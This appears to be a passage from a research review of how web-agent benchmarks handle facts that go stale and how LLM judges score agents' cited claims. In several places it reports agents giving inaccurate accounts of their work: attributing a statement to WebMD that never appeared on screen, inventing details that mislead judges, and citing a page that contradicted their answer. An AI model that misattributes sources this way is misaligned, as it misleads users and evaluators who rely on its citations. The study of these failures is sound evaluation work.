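Asking a language model to settle conflicts between sources creates a further problem for builders. Metales and colleagues showed models false claims about invented people, either in one news report or in three identical copies from different outlets.

| Model | Accepted with one report | Accepted with three copies | Three copies, labelled as one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 6% | 71% | 74% |
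| phi4 | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

The two smaller models, Llama and phi4, treated copies as confirmation and ignored the label, while Gemini 2.5 Pro followed it. All four models tested are older than the leading models of late 2026, which may do better. Removing copies before the model sees them is safer than relying on a label. In a later test with real articles, giving phi4 only one report from each group of copies cut its acceptance of copied lies from about 60% to 9%, but it also accepted 2.4 percentage points fewer true claims.

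When several AI models read the same museum page, their answers are not independent evidence. *Where Is the Truth When AI Agents Disagree?* (2026) adapts truth discovery to AI agents and gives less weight to agents that depend on each other. A benchmark builder could similarly give less weight to agreement between extraction models that have made the same errors before.

### How a stored value ages

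Even a correctly chosen value will eventually go out of date. The simplest model assumes that a fact changes at random moments at a constant average rate r, whether or not it has changed recently. The probability that it has changed at least once after time t is then:

P(stale) = 1 − exp(−rt)

*Synchronizing a database to Improve Freshness* (Cho and Garcia-Molina, 2000) used this model to work out how often a search engine should revisit pages. If the engine checks a page at regular intervals of length I, the average share of time that its copy is stale is:

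average staleness = 1 − (1 − exp(−rI))/(rI)

For a fact that changes once a year on average, such as the opening hours of an imaginary museum, the formulas give these results:

| Recheck interval | Stale on average | Stale just before the next check |
|---|---|---|
| Week | 1.0% | 1.9% |
| Month | 4.1% | 8.0% |
| Quarter | 11.5% | 22.1% |
| Year | 36.8% | 63.2% |

The second column matters for a benchmark that researchers may run on any day. The third matters if many teams test their agents just before the maintainers' next recheck.

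Most tasks depend on several facts. If a task has 15 independent facts and each changes at a rate of 0.1 a year, each has a 90% chance of still being current after a year, but the chance that all 15 are current is only exp(−15 × 0.1), or about 22%. The task goes out of date like a single fact that changes 1.5 times a year. If the maintainers recheck all 15 facts together every quarter, the task is fully current 83% of the time on average. Monthly checks raise this to 94%.

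Checking facts one at a time makes it harder to have all of them current at once. *The Careless Coupon Collector's Problem* (2026) studies a program that revisits one saved page per step while any page may go stale. Suppose a maintainer has 15 pages, checks one a day in a fixed order, and each page has a 1% chance of changing per day. On average, each page is current 93% of the time, but all 15 are current only 35% of the time. Rechecking all of a task's facts just before a test avoids this problem.

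Cho and Garcia-Molina tested the constant-rate model by downloading about 720,000 pages from 270 popular websites every day from February to June 1999. Among pages that changed every ten days on average, the gaps between changes closely matched the model's prediction. But daily visits couldn't detect multiple changes within a day, and four months was too short to test the model on pages that rarely change. They also warned that some pages may change on a regular schedule.

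Museums often change their opening hours on fixed dates. If a museum switches between summer and winter hours on 1 April and 1 October, a maintainer who checks on 1 January and 1 July will have the wrong hours for half the year. Checking on 2 April and 2 October instead cuts that to two days. The constant-rate model can't be used to find the better schedule because it assumes that a change is equally likely on any date.

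### A test on LiveSearch

LiveSearch, the benchmark of financial questions with daily updated answers, is a newer test of the model. Wang and colleagues report that 67 of its 109 gold answers changed between the first and second day. If every answer changed at the same constant rate, 42/109, or 38.5%, would stay the same each day, and 0.385², or about 15%, would stay the same on both days. Under the model, about 93 answers would therefore change at least once in two days, but only 76 did.

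The pattern of changes shows why:

| | Predicted with one rate | Observed |
|---|---|---|
| Changed on both days | 41 | 60 |
| Changed on one day only | 52 | 16 |
| Never changed | 16 | 33 |

Of the 67 answers that changed on the first day, 60 (90%) changed again on the second. Of the 42 that stayed the same on the first day, nine (21%) changed on the second. If all questions changed at the same rate, these two percentages should have been about equal.

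A mix of fast and slow facts fits better. If some answers all have the same daily chance of changing and the rest never change, the observed counts imply about 77 fast answers, each with an 88% chance of changing per day. This is close to the 81 questions about trading records and company valuations. The slow answers do sometimes change, but clearly much less often.

A single average rate would therefore have maintainers check interest rates too often and share prices too seldom. It would also distort forecasts, because the fast-changing facts expire first and leave mostly slow-changing ones behind. If 12% of a benchmark's tasks expire in the first year, a constant rate implies that about 23% will have expired after two, but the figure would be lower with a mix of fast and slow tasks.

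### Rechecking by type of fact

Maintainers who can make only a limited number of checks get a higher average freshness by checking every item equally often than by checking items in proportion to how often they change. Cho and Garcia-Molina proved that this is always true unless all items change at the same rate. Suppose one page changes nine times a day, another changes once a day, and a program can make one check a day. A fresh copy of the first page will soon be out of date, while a copy of the second may stay correct for hours. They roughly estimate that checking the second page gives nine times the benefit.

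The best schedule gives few or no checks to items that change too fast to follow. For five pages that change one, two, three, four and five times a day, the best way to divide five daily checks is 1.15, 1.36, 1.35, 1.14 and zero, respectively. This suggests that a benchmark should not store fast-changing answers at all. An answer such as a free booking slot should come from a program that runs at test time, as in LiveSearch, or from a snapshot or replica.

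For the remaining facts, a builder can set a limit on staleness. When the limit s is small, the formula for average staleness simplifies to a recheck interval of about 2s/r. The change rates in this table are assumptions for illustration:

| Fact | Assumed changes per year | Interval for 5% average staleness |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended length of a visit | 0.1 | 1 year |
| Ticket price | 0.5 | 11 weeks |
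| Opening hours | 1 | 5 weeks |
| Hotel room price | 100 | 9 hours |
| Free booking slot | 3,650 | 15 minutes |

This rule makes the number of checks proportional to the change rate, so the last two rows need many checks. It suits builders who want every stored fact to meet the same standard, provided they first remove the facts they can't recheck often enough. A venue that appears in many tasks is also worth checking more often, because one stale value can make several answers wrong.

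To use the rule, builders need change rates for facts, and page changes are a poor substitute. Mansoor, Ahmad and Yoon (2026), in *Risk-Constrained Freshness-Aware Semantic Caching for Open-Web Retrieval-Augmented LLMs*, downloaded pages for about 8,000 search queries and checked them again after an hour, 12 hours, a day and a week. They then estimated the half-life of each type of page, meaning the time after which half have changed:

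| Type of query | Half-life of the pages |
|---|---|
| History and definitions | 22 days |
| Company and policy facts | 16 days |
| Financial and news facts | 15 hours |
| Live scores and prices | 3 hours |

Pages about historical facts can change every few weeks even though the facts don't, for example when a site edits a sidebar. In a sample of 396 page changes, a small language model classified only 34.3% as affecting the answer. A benchmark builder who counted every page change would therefore overestimate how fast answers go stale by a factor of about three. The exact share is uncertain because the model was small. The two longest half-lives are also estimated from only a week of observations.

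Blocked pages can bias such estimates in the other direction. Live scoreboards often blocked the researchers' program, which initially made fast-changing pages look steadier than financial news. Mansoor and colleagues also tried checking with servers whether a page had changed before downloading it again, but only 11.3% returned the standard "not modified" reply. *A Scalable Crawling Algorithm Utilizing Noisy Change-Indicating Signals* (2025) therefore seems right to treat signs of change as unreliable. A "last updated" notice can prompt an early recheck, but its absence doesn't show that the hours are still correct.

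*ChurnBench* (Singh, Priyam and Bhowmick, 2026) tested refresh schedules with an AI agent that used stored copies of a simulated company's data to answer 180 questions about its software licences. A program recorded every change in the company, so the researchers could tell whether a wrong answer had been right when the agent's copy was last refreshed. They called such answers freshness errors.

With scheduled refreshes, the agent made seven freshness errors when the store was one day old and four when it was 28 days old. Without them, it made seven after one day and 45 after 28 days. The errors after 28 days depended on the type of data:

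| Data | Refresh interval | Errors with refreshes | Errors without refreshes |
|---|---|---|---|
| User status | 1 day | 0 | 15 |
| Licence assignments | 1 day | 0 | 10 |
| Prices | 7 days | 4 | 20 |
| Contract terms | 30 days | 0 | 0 |

In both cases, the copies of contract terms were 29 days old but caused no errors, because contracts rarely changed. Singh and colleagues conclude that exposure to stale data depends on the refresh interval multiplied by the change rate, or rI in Cho and Garcia-Molina's formula. By this logic, a benchmark released in 2024 can be more current than one released in 2026 if its maintainers recheck it often enough.

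The experiment supports refreshing by type of data, but it can't confirm the constant-rate model, because the simulator generated its changes from that model. It also used one language model and invented data, so the error counts don't carry over to museum websites. A problem with the system's counter of expired data should carry over, though. The counter read zero both with and without refreshes, because switching off refreshes also switched off the expiry check. Singh and colleagues recommend recording when each type of data was last refreshed.

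## Experiments on scoring agents while the web changes

The researchers could change one thing at a time in ChurnBench's simulated company. Researchers can't stop the real web from changing, but they can save an agent's finished work and vary the day on which a judge checks it. Huang and colleagues did this in November 2026 with EverydayBench, their benchmark of everyday requests with success criteria instead of gold answers.

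### The same work, scored up to 30 days later

EverydayBench has 77 tasks, such as choosing a product, planning a trip or collecting wage figures. At least three people agreed on the criteria for each task. Scoring has three stages:

1. A program tests whatever the submission alone can settle, such as whether the costs add up.
2. A language model, GPT-5.4, opens each page the agent cited, as it stands at the time of scoring, and decides whether it supports the agent's claim fully, partly or not at all. If the page won't open, the claim counts as unverified rather than false.
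3. The same model scores each part of the work from 1 to 5, using the earlier findings and written descriptions of what earns a 1, a 3 and a 5.

To pass a task, an agent needs a weighted average of at least 85% and no part scored below 3. Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.1 tied for first, each passing 54.55% of the tasks. Across all 23 combinations of agent and model, 32.30% of runs passed.

Huang and colleagues measured the effect of delay by scoring one set of outputs for all 77 tasks three times. In a second test, three agents did the tasks twice, 30 days apart, and the judge scored each run promptly.

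| What changed | What stayed the same | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring 20 days later | Outputs and criteria | Mean score fell from 68.98% to 63.01% |
| Scoring 30 days later | Outputs and criteria | Mean score fell from 68.98% to 61.42% |
| Running and scoring 30 days later | Agents, requests and criteria | No systematic fall, same ranking by average score |

If the tasks had become harder during the month, the fresh runs should have scored lower too. The old outputs therefore lost their 7.56 points mainly because of the time that passed between the run and the scoring. Variation in the judge's scores is too small to explain the loss, since five scorings of one fixed run ranged from 85.52% to 86.26%. A benchmark that checks claims against live pages should do so as soon as the agent finishes.

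A claim loses its support when a shop raises a price, moves the page or blocks the judge. Huang and colleagues don't separate these causes, so the loss doesn't measure how many facts changed. If the museum moved its price list to a new address and still charged €14, the agent's claim would become unverified even though it was still true.

The score fell by about 0.30 points a day in the first 20 days and 0.16 in the next ten. This slowdown would fit LiveSearch's mix of fast- and slow-changing facts, though three measurements can't establish the shape of the curve. A one-day delay would lower the score by an estimated 0.3 points if the fall was steady between the first two measurements, or 0.4 if it followed a curve that levels off. Both estimates could be far too low if many facts change within hours, because the researchers did not score the outputs between the first day and the twentieth.

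A small loss in average score can turn many passes into failures. In the main results, 31.72% of runs pass at the 85% mark, but only 18.39% would pass at 90%. If a delay lowered every run's score by five points, the pass rate would drop to about 18%. Real losses would vary more, and would probably be larger for tasks about prices and availability.

Comparisons between agents held up better over the month than the old outputs did. On single tasks, 299 of 342 pairwise orderings (87.4%) stayed the same between the two rounds of fresh runs. The other 12.6% changed, so a single task is a poor basis for ranking two agents. Three agents and 77 tasks give only 231 pairs, so the 342 must include other comparisons.

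Huang and colleagues regard it as intended that scores fall as the delay before scoring grows, because outdated work is less useful to a person who acts on it. This reasoning fits a shopper who waits three weeks, but it is weaker for comparing agents, since an agent can't foresee a price rise and one scored three weeks late would start about six points behind.

### How often the judge misses a wrong value

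Huang and colleagues also planted 472 faults in agents' work to test whether the judge would detect them. They compared their full method with a simpler judge that received one general prompt.

| Planted fault | Caught by the full method | Caught by the simpler judge |
|---|---|---|
| Citation swapped for a page on another site | 97.4% | 97.4% |
| Citation swapped for another page on the same site | 88.9% | 77.8% |
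| One value changed, such as a price | 85.8% | 74.2% |
| One name changed | 90.8% | 73.9% |
| All faults | 90.7% | 80.7% |

Changed values are the most relevant fault for prices and opening hours, and the full method did worst on them, missing 17 of 120. It also flagged 14 of 120 unaltered claims (11.7%). The researchers didn't test the simpler judge on unaltered claims, so some of the full method's advantage could come from flagging more claims in general.

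False alarms matter more when most claims are correct. If 10 of an agent's 100 claims contained a wrong value, the judge would flag about nine of those and about 11 of the 90 correct ones, so more than half of its flags would be mistaken. EverydayBench limits their effect by weighing each finding in the third stage instead of failing the task automatically.

Two people independently labelled 90 pairs of claims and cited pages. Their average agreement with the judge was 0.709 on weighted Cohen's kappa, compared with 0.810 between themselves. On the 1-to-5 scores, the judge agreed with people (0.628) almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.642). The gap between the judge and people is therefore larger for checking claims against pages than for grading the finished work.

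When a claim doesn't match the page it cites, the mismatch alone doesn't show whether the agent made a mistake or the page changed. In one run, an agent wrote that CVPR 2027 would be in Nashville, while the page it cited listed Seattle. The agent had apparently relied on memory of an earlier meeting. But the judge would reach the same verdict if an agent had copied the page correctly and the organisers had then moved the conference.

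All four kinds of planted fault changed the agent's claim or its citation, and none changed the page, so the test did not cover claims that match an outdated page.

### Three other judges

Gou, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Mind2Web 2*, built a separate judging program for each of their 130 search tasks. Many of the correct answers change over time, so the program stores requirements instead of an answer. It arranges them as a tree, with a yes-or-no check at the end of each branch. One model extracts names, prices and web addresses from the agent's answer, and another checks each statement against the cited page. The score of any point in the tree follows three rules:

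- If a critical check below it fails, the score is 0.
- If all critical checks pass, the score is the average of the non-critical parts.
- If there are only critical checks and all pass, the score is 1.

When a task asks for five pieces of furniture within a budget, an agent that finds four suitable pieces scores 0.8 if their total price is within the budget and 0 if it isn't. The scoring trees have 50 nodes on average and up to 603. The best system in the original tests, OpenAI Deep Research, fully completed 28% of the tasks. People completed 54% of a sample of 30 tasks.

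Gou and colleagues report that 99.03% of the automated judges' individual checks were correct. A person repeated 720 checks and disagreed with 35, so agreement was initially about 95%. An experienced developer of the judges reviewed those 35 disagreements and attributed 27 to human error. The team excluded another because it was caused by conflicting sources, which left seven errors by the judges. The review covered only disagreements, so it couldn't find cases in which the person and the judge made the same mistake.

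Four of the seven errors occurred because the relevant text was in a collapsed section of the page, where the judge couldn't see it. The same problem would occur if a museum's website listed its holiday hours under a "show more" button.

WebJudge, the judge that Xue and colleagues built for Online-Mind2Web, works from screenshots saved during the run. A language model first lists the key points of the request. It then rates each screenshot's relevance from 1 to 5 and discards the less relevant ones. Finally, it uses the key points, the remaining screenshots and the list of actions to decide whether the agent succeeded. Discarding screenshots keeps long runs manageable, and WebJudge's agreement with human judgments stayed fairly high even at 80 steps.

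With OpenAI's o4-mini as the model, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of runs, compared with 78.7% for WebVoyager's judge. Raw agreement can overstate a judge's accuracy when agents fail most tasks. Four of the six agents failed about 70% of the tasks, so a judge that marked every run as a failure would have agreed with people about 70% of the time on those agents. The published success rates imply a kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, of about 0.65 to 0.74 for WebJudge, depending on the agent. WebJudge also gave all six agents lower success rates than people did, such as 47.3% versus 56.3% for Claude Computer Use 3.7. Akkil and colleagues avoided such gaps by having people grade every run.

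Xue and colleagues left the agent's final answer out of WebJudge's input because some agents don't return one and others invent details that mislead the judge. An agent could therefore open the museum's page, see 18:00, tell the user 17:00 and still pass. The human graders also worked from the request, actions and screenshots, so the agreement figure doesn't reveal this weakness.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) brings the final answer back into the assessment. Each of its 220 tasks, 70 in English and 150 in Korean, has a list of the information an agent must see to justify an answer. The judge first writes down the evidence visible in the saved screenshots, then matches it to the list and to the agent's claims. The judge never revisits the website, so later changes to a page can't alter the verdict.

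The researchers report three rates. Task success means that the answer appears to fulfil the request. Evidence success also requires the agent to have seen the necessary information, and grounded success requires that this information support the main claims in the answer. The English results for three commercial agents show how much the choice of rate matters:

| Agent | Task success | Evidence success | Grounded success |
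|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 87.14% | 70.00% | 55.71% |
| Claude | 80.00% | 57.14% | 35.71% |
| GPT | 70.00% | 61.43% | 51.43% |

Claude scores ten points higher than GPT on task success but almost 16 points lower on grounded success. In one run, an agent confidently attributed a statement about burnout to the medical site WebMD. It had reached only a page of loosely related search results, and the statement appeared nowhere on the screen.

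EVIDENT's judge agreed with people on 91.27% of judgments from 126 runs (kappa 0.864). When the evidence was written down first, agreement ranged from 89% to 97% depending on the length of the run, compared with 58% to 72% when the judge worked directly from the images. But later steps miss any detail left out of the written evidence, as happened with a product photo that supported an agent's answer.

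### When the cited page is wrong or out of date

The next table applies the four judges' published rules to the museum example. These are predictions from the rules, not results of experiments.

| What the agent did | EverydayBench | Mind2Web 2 | WebJudge | EVIDENT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly reported 18:00 from the official page, which changed to 17:30 before scoring | Finds the claim unsupported | Depends on when the page was copied | Unaffected | Unaffected |
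| Reported 17:00 and cited only the old blog | Accepts it unless the criteria require the official page | Accepts it | Sees the blog but ignores the answer | Accepts it unless the evidence list requires the official page |
| Reported 17:00 and cited both pages | Gets two opposite findings to weigh | Accepts it | Ignores the answer | Has no stated rule |
| Reported 18:00 from memory without opening a page | Deducts points for the missing source | Rejects the unsourced claim | Probably fails the run | Grants task success only |

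Gou and colleagues explicitly assume that cited pages are truthful, and they leave the credibility of sources outside their study. If an agent cites several pages, only one needs to support the claim. LongSearchEval's judge, by contrast, considers conflicting pages together.

This assumption determined the judge's verdict in one case, where an agent gave the year 2016 and cited two sources, one with 2016 and the other with 2017. The human evaluator relied on the second source and rejected the answer, while the judge accepted it because one source matched. Gou and colleagues consider 2017 the wrong year, so the judge was right, but it would also have accepted 2017 if the agent had given that year.

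EVIDENT's judges also disagreed about which page was an acceptable source. For a question about a city's alerts, a person and a GPT judge accepted an answer taken from search results, while Qwen and Gemini judges required the city's own alerts page. The screenshots can't settle this, so the builder has to decide in advance whether the official page is required and write that into the request or the evidence list.

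Saved screenshots handle pages that change after the run, and requiring agents to use the official page rules out the old blog. But if the museum hasn't updated its own site, all four judges can still give credit for the wrong time.

### The case for freezing the web

Ishmam and Marino argue that live sites are unsuitable for measuring how agents cope with change. Websites often take months or years to change substantially, so the tests would have to run that long. Meanwhile, the correct answers may change along with the design, which makes it hard to tell why a score fell. Ishmam and Marino also expect sites' defences against bots to become stricter.

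They also considered the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of old web pages, and rejected it as a test environment. It contains only pages that somebody saved, so an agent that follows a link to any other page may reach an error. It also limits how many requests a visitor can make, which rules out large tests without permission.

TimeWarp's six-version replicas avoid both problems. They cover an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, with 231 goals that an agent can attempt in every version. A site's design had a large effect on agents that work from images. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model, completed 2.6% to 21.4% of tasks, depending on the version, when it received screenshots with labelled buttons and links. It completed 20.4% to 27.8% when it received the pages' code instead.

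Ishmam and Marino also trained a text-only model, Qwen-3 4B, on recordings from different versions. These are its success rates on the first five:

| Training | Version 1 (oldest) | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 | Version 5 (modern) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% |
| Version 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% |
| Versions 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% |

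Training on the oldest design barely raised the score on that design and roughly halved the score on the modern one. The model trained on five designs scored 29.7% on the sixth, which was not in its training data. The goals and facts were identical throughout, so stale answers can't explain the differences. On a live site, a maintainer who saw a score fall from 19% to 10% after a redesign might wrongly conclude that the gold answers were out of date.

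This is the strongest evidence for controlled sites, though it comes from small open models, and the leading agents of late 2026 may be less sensitive. It also covers only changes in site design. One TimeWarp question asks for the current mayor of New York City "according to the article", and the gold answer is Eric Adams, whose term ended in 2025. The wording keeps that answer correct inside the replica, so an agent that named the actual current mayor would fail. The benchmark can't show whether an agent would notice that the article is out of date.

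*MobilityBench* (Song, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives agents saved responses from a map service instead of saved websites. The researchers built its 100,000 tasks, in more than 350 cities, from spoken requests to Amap, a large Chinese navigation service. While preparing the gold answers, they recorded Amap's responses about places, routes, traffic and weather. When an agent asks for a route, the benchmark returns the recorded response, so changes in traffic can't affect comparisons between agents.

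If an agent's request doesn't exactly match one the builders recorded, the benchmark searches for a similar place name or the nearest recorded coordinates, up to a maximum distance. This keeps more tasks usable, but a nearby starting point can be on the wrong side of a river or motorway and have a very different route. If the search finds nothing close enough, the request counts as a failure, so a sensible request that nobody recorded can lower an agent's score.

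The best combination of model and agent design, which used Gemini 3 Pro Preview, passed 69.09% of a sample of 7,098 tasks. Song and colleagues' main results all come from recorded responses, so they support fair comparisons between agents but don't show that an agent would do equally well with today's traffic. The same limit applies to WorldTravel's replica and to the recorded tool responses in DynamicMCPBench.

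### The case for live sites

Xue and colleagues argue that frozen environments leave out too much of the web, because saved pages limit exploration and good replicas are too hard to build in large numbers. Online-Mind2Web covers 136 websites, while TimeWarp covers three. Ishmam and Marino accept this narrower coverage because building six versions of each site takes about six times as much work as building one.

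The variety of sites in a benchmark can change how capable agents appear. Xue and colleagues wrote a simple agent that searched Google, opened a result and looked for the answer without using the site further. It solved 51% of a sample of WebVoyager tasks but only 22% of a sample of Online-Mind2Web tasks. Both benchmarks use live sites, so the comparison supports using a wide range of sites and harder tasks, but it doesn't test the benefit of using live pages.

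Gou and colleagues identified 57 tasks whose answers explicitly vary with time, such as finding a hotel room for a particular date. Most AI systems did worse on these than on the other tasks, often because they returned outdated or invented information. People and OpenAI's Operator, which browse live pages, did about as well on them as on the other tasks, or better. Testing on fixed copies of the pages would have hidden this difference between systems that find current information and systems that rely on old copies.

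EverydayBench gives less support for testing agents on live sites. Huang and colleagues tested one agent on 25 tasks, first with search alone and then with a browser it could operate. With the browser, it changed a shop's currency, sorted listings and filled in a form for an insurance quote. Its average score rose only from 77.4% to 78.4%, and its pass rate was 32% both times. With so few tasks, the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit.

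Even in their live benchmark, Gou and colleagues exclude exchange rates and other answers that change constantly, because scoring would be unstable. They also avoid requests for the "cheapest" item unless a fixed set of sources can verify it. The benchmark tests hotel availability, but it provides little evidence about questions whose answers may change between the agent's visit and the judge's.

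Supporters of frozen copies and supporters of live sites mostly measure different things. To measure how much realism a frozen copy loses, a team would have to run the same agents on the same tasks on both the copy and the original site, on the day the copy is made. If the agents ranked the same way and failed the same tasks on both, the copy would be an adequate substitute for that site.

A benchmark can make scoring repeatable without freezing the sites. As in EVIDENT, it can save what an agent sees on live pages so that anyone can later check the verdict against the same evidence. This preserves variety and avoids the loss that EverydayBench's old outputs suffered. However, a second agent may still face different conditions, because prices may have changed by the time it starts.

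### Testing judges on pages that disagree

None of the accuracy figures for these judges measures how often they detect a source conflict. EverydayBench's planted faults left the pages unchanged, and Gou and colleagues encountered only one conflict in 720 checks. The people who checked WebJudge and EVIDENT looked at the same screenshots as the judges, so the people and the judges could accept the same wrong page. The closest evidence comes from Mishra and colleagues, whose judges agreed only moderately with people on whether a response suited the type of conflict.

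A replica makes a direct test possible, because the builder knows the true closing time and controls every page. The builder could write one answer that gives 18:00 and another that gives 17:00, and show both to the judge in four situations:

| Official page | Blog | True closing time | What a wrong verdict would reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18:00 | 18:00 | 18:00 | The judge misreads pages |
| 18:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 | The judge accepts any supporting page |
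| 18:00 | 17:00 | 17:00 | The judge trusts official pages too much |
| 17:00 | 17:00 | 18:00 | The judge can't detect an error that all sources share |

In the second and third situations, the pages are identical but the true hours differ. A judge needs further evidence to tell them apart, such as a recent date on the blog post or a notice of new hours. The builder could add such a clue to half of the trials and measure whether the judge uses it. In the fourth situation, no judge can judge correctly from the pages alone, so accepting 17:00 would not show poor judgment.

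TimeWarp's method would also work if the design stayed the same and the facts changed. A builder could create six versions of a site, each with new prices and opening hours. An agent that repeated an old answer would then fail, and the builder would know why. If judges scored the same saved outputs after an hour, a day and a week, the experiment would also cover the period before EverydayBench's first delayed measurement at 20 days.
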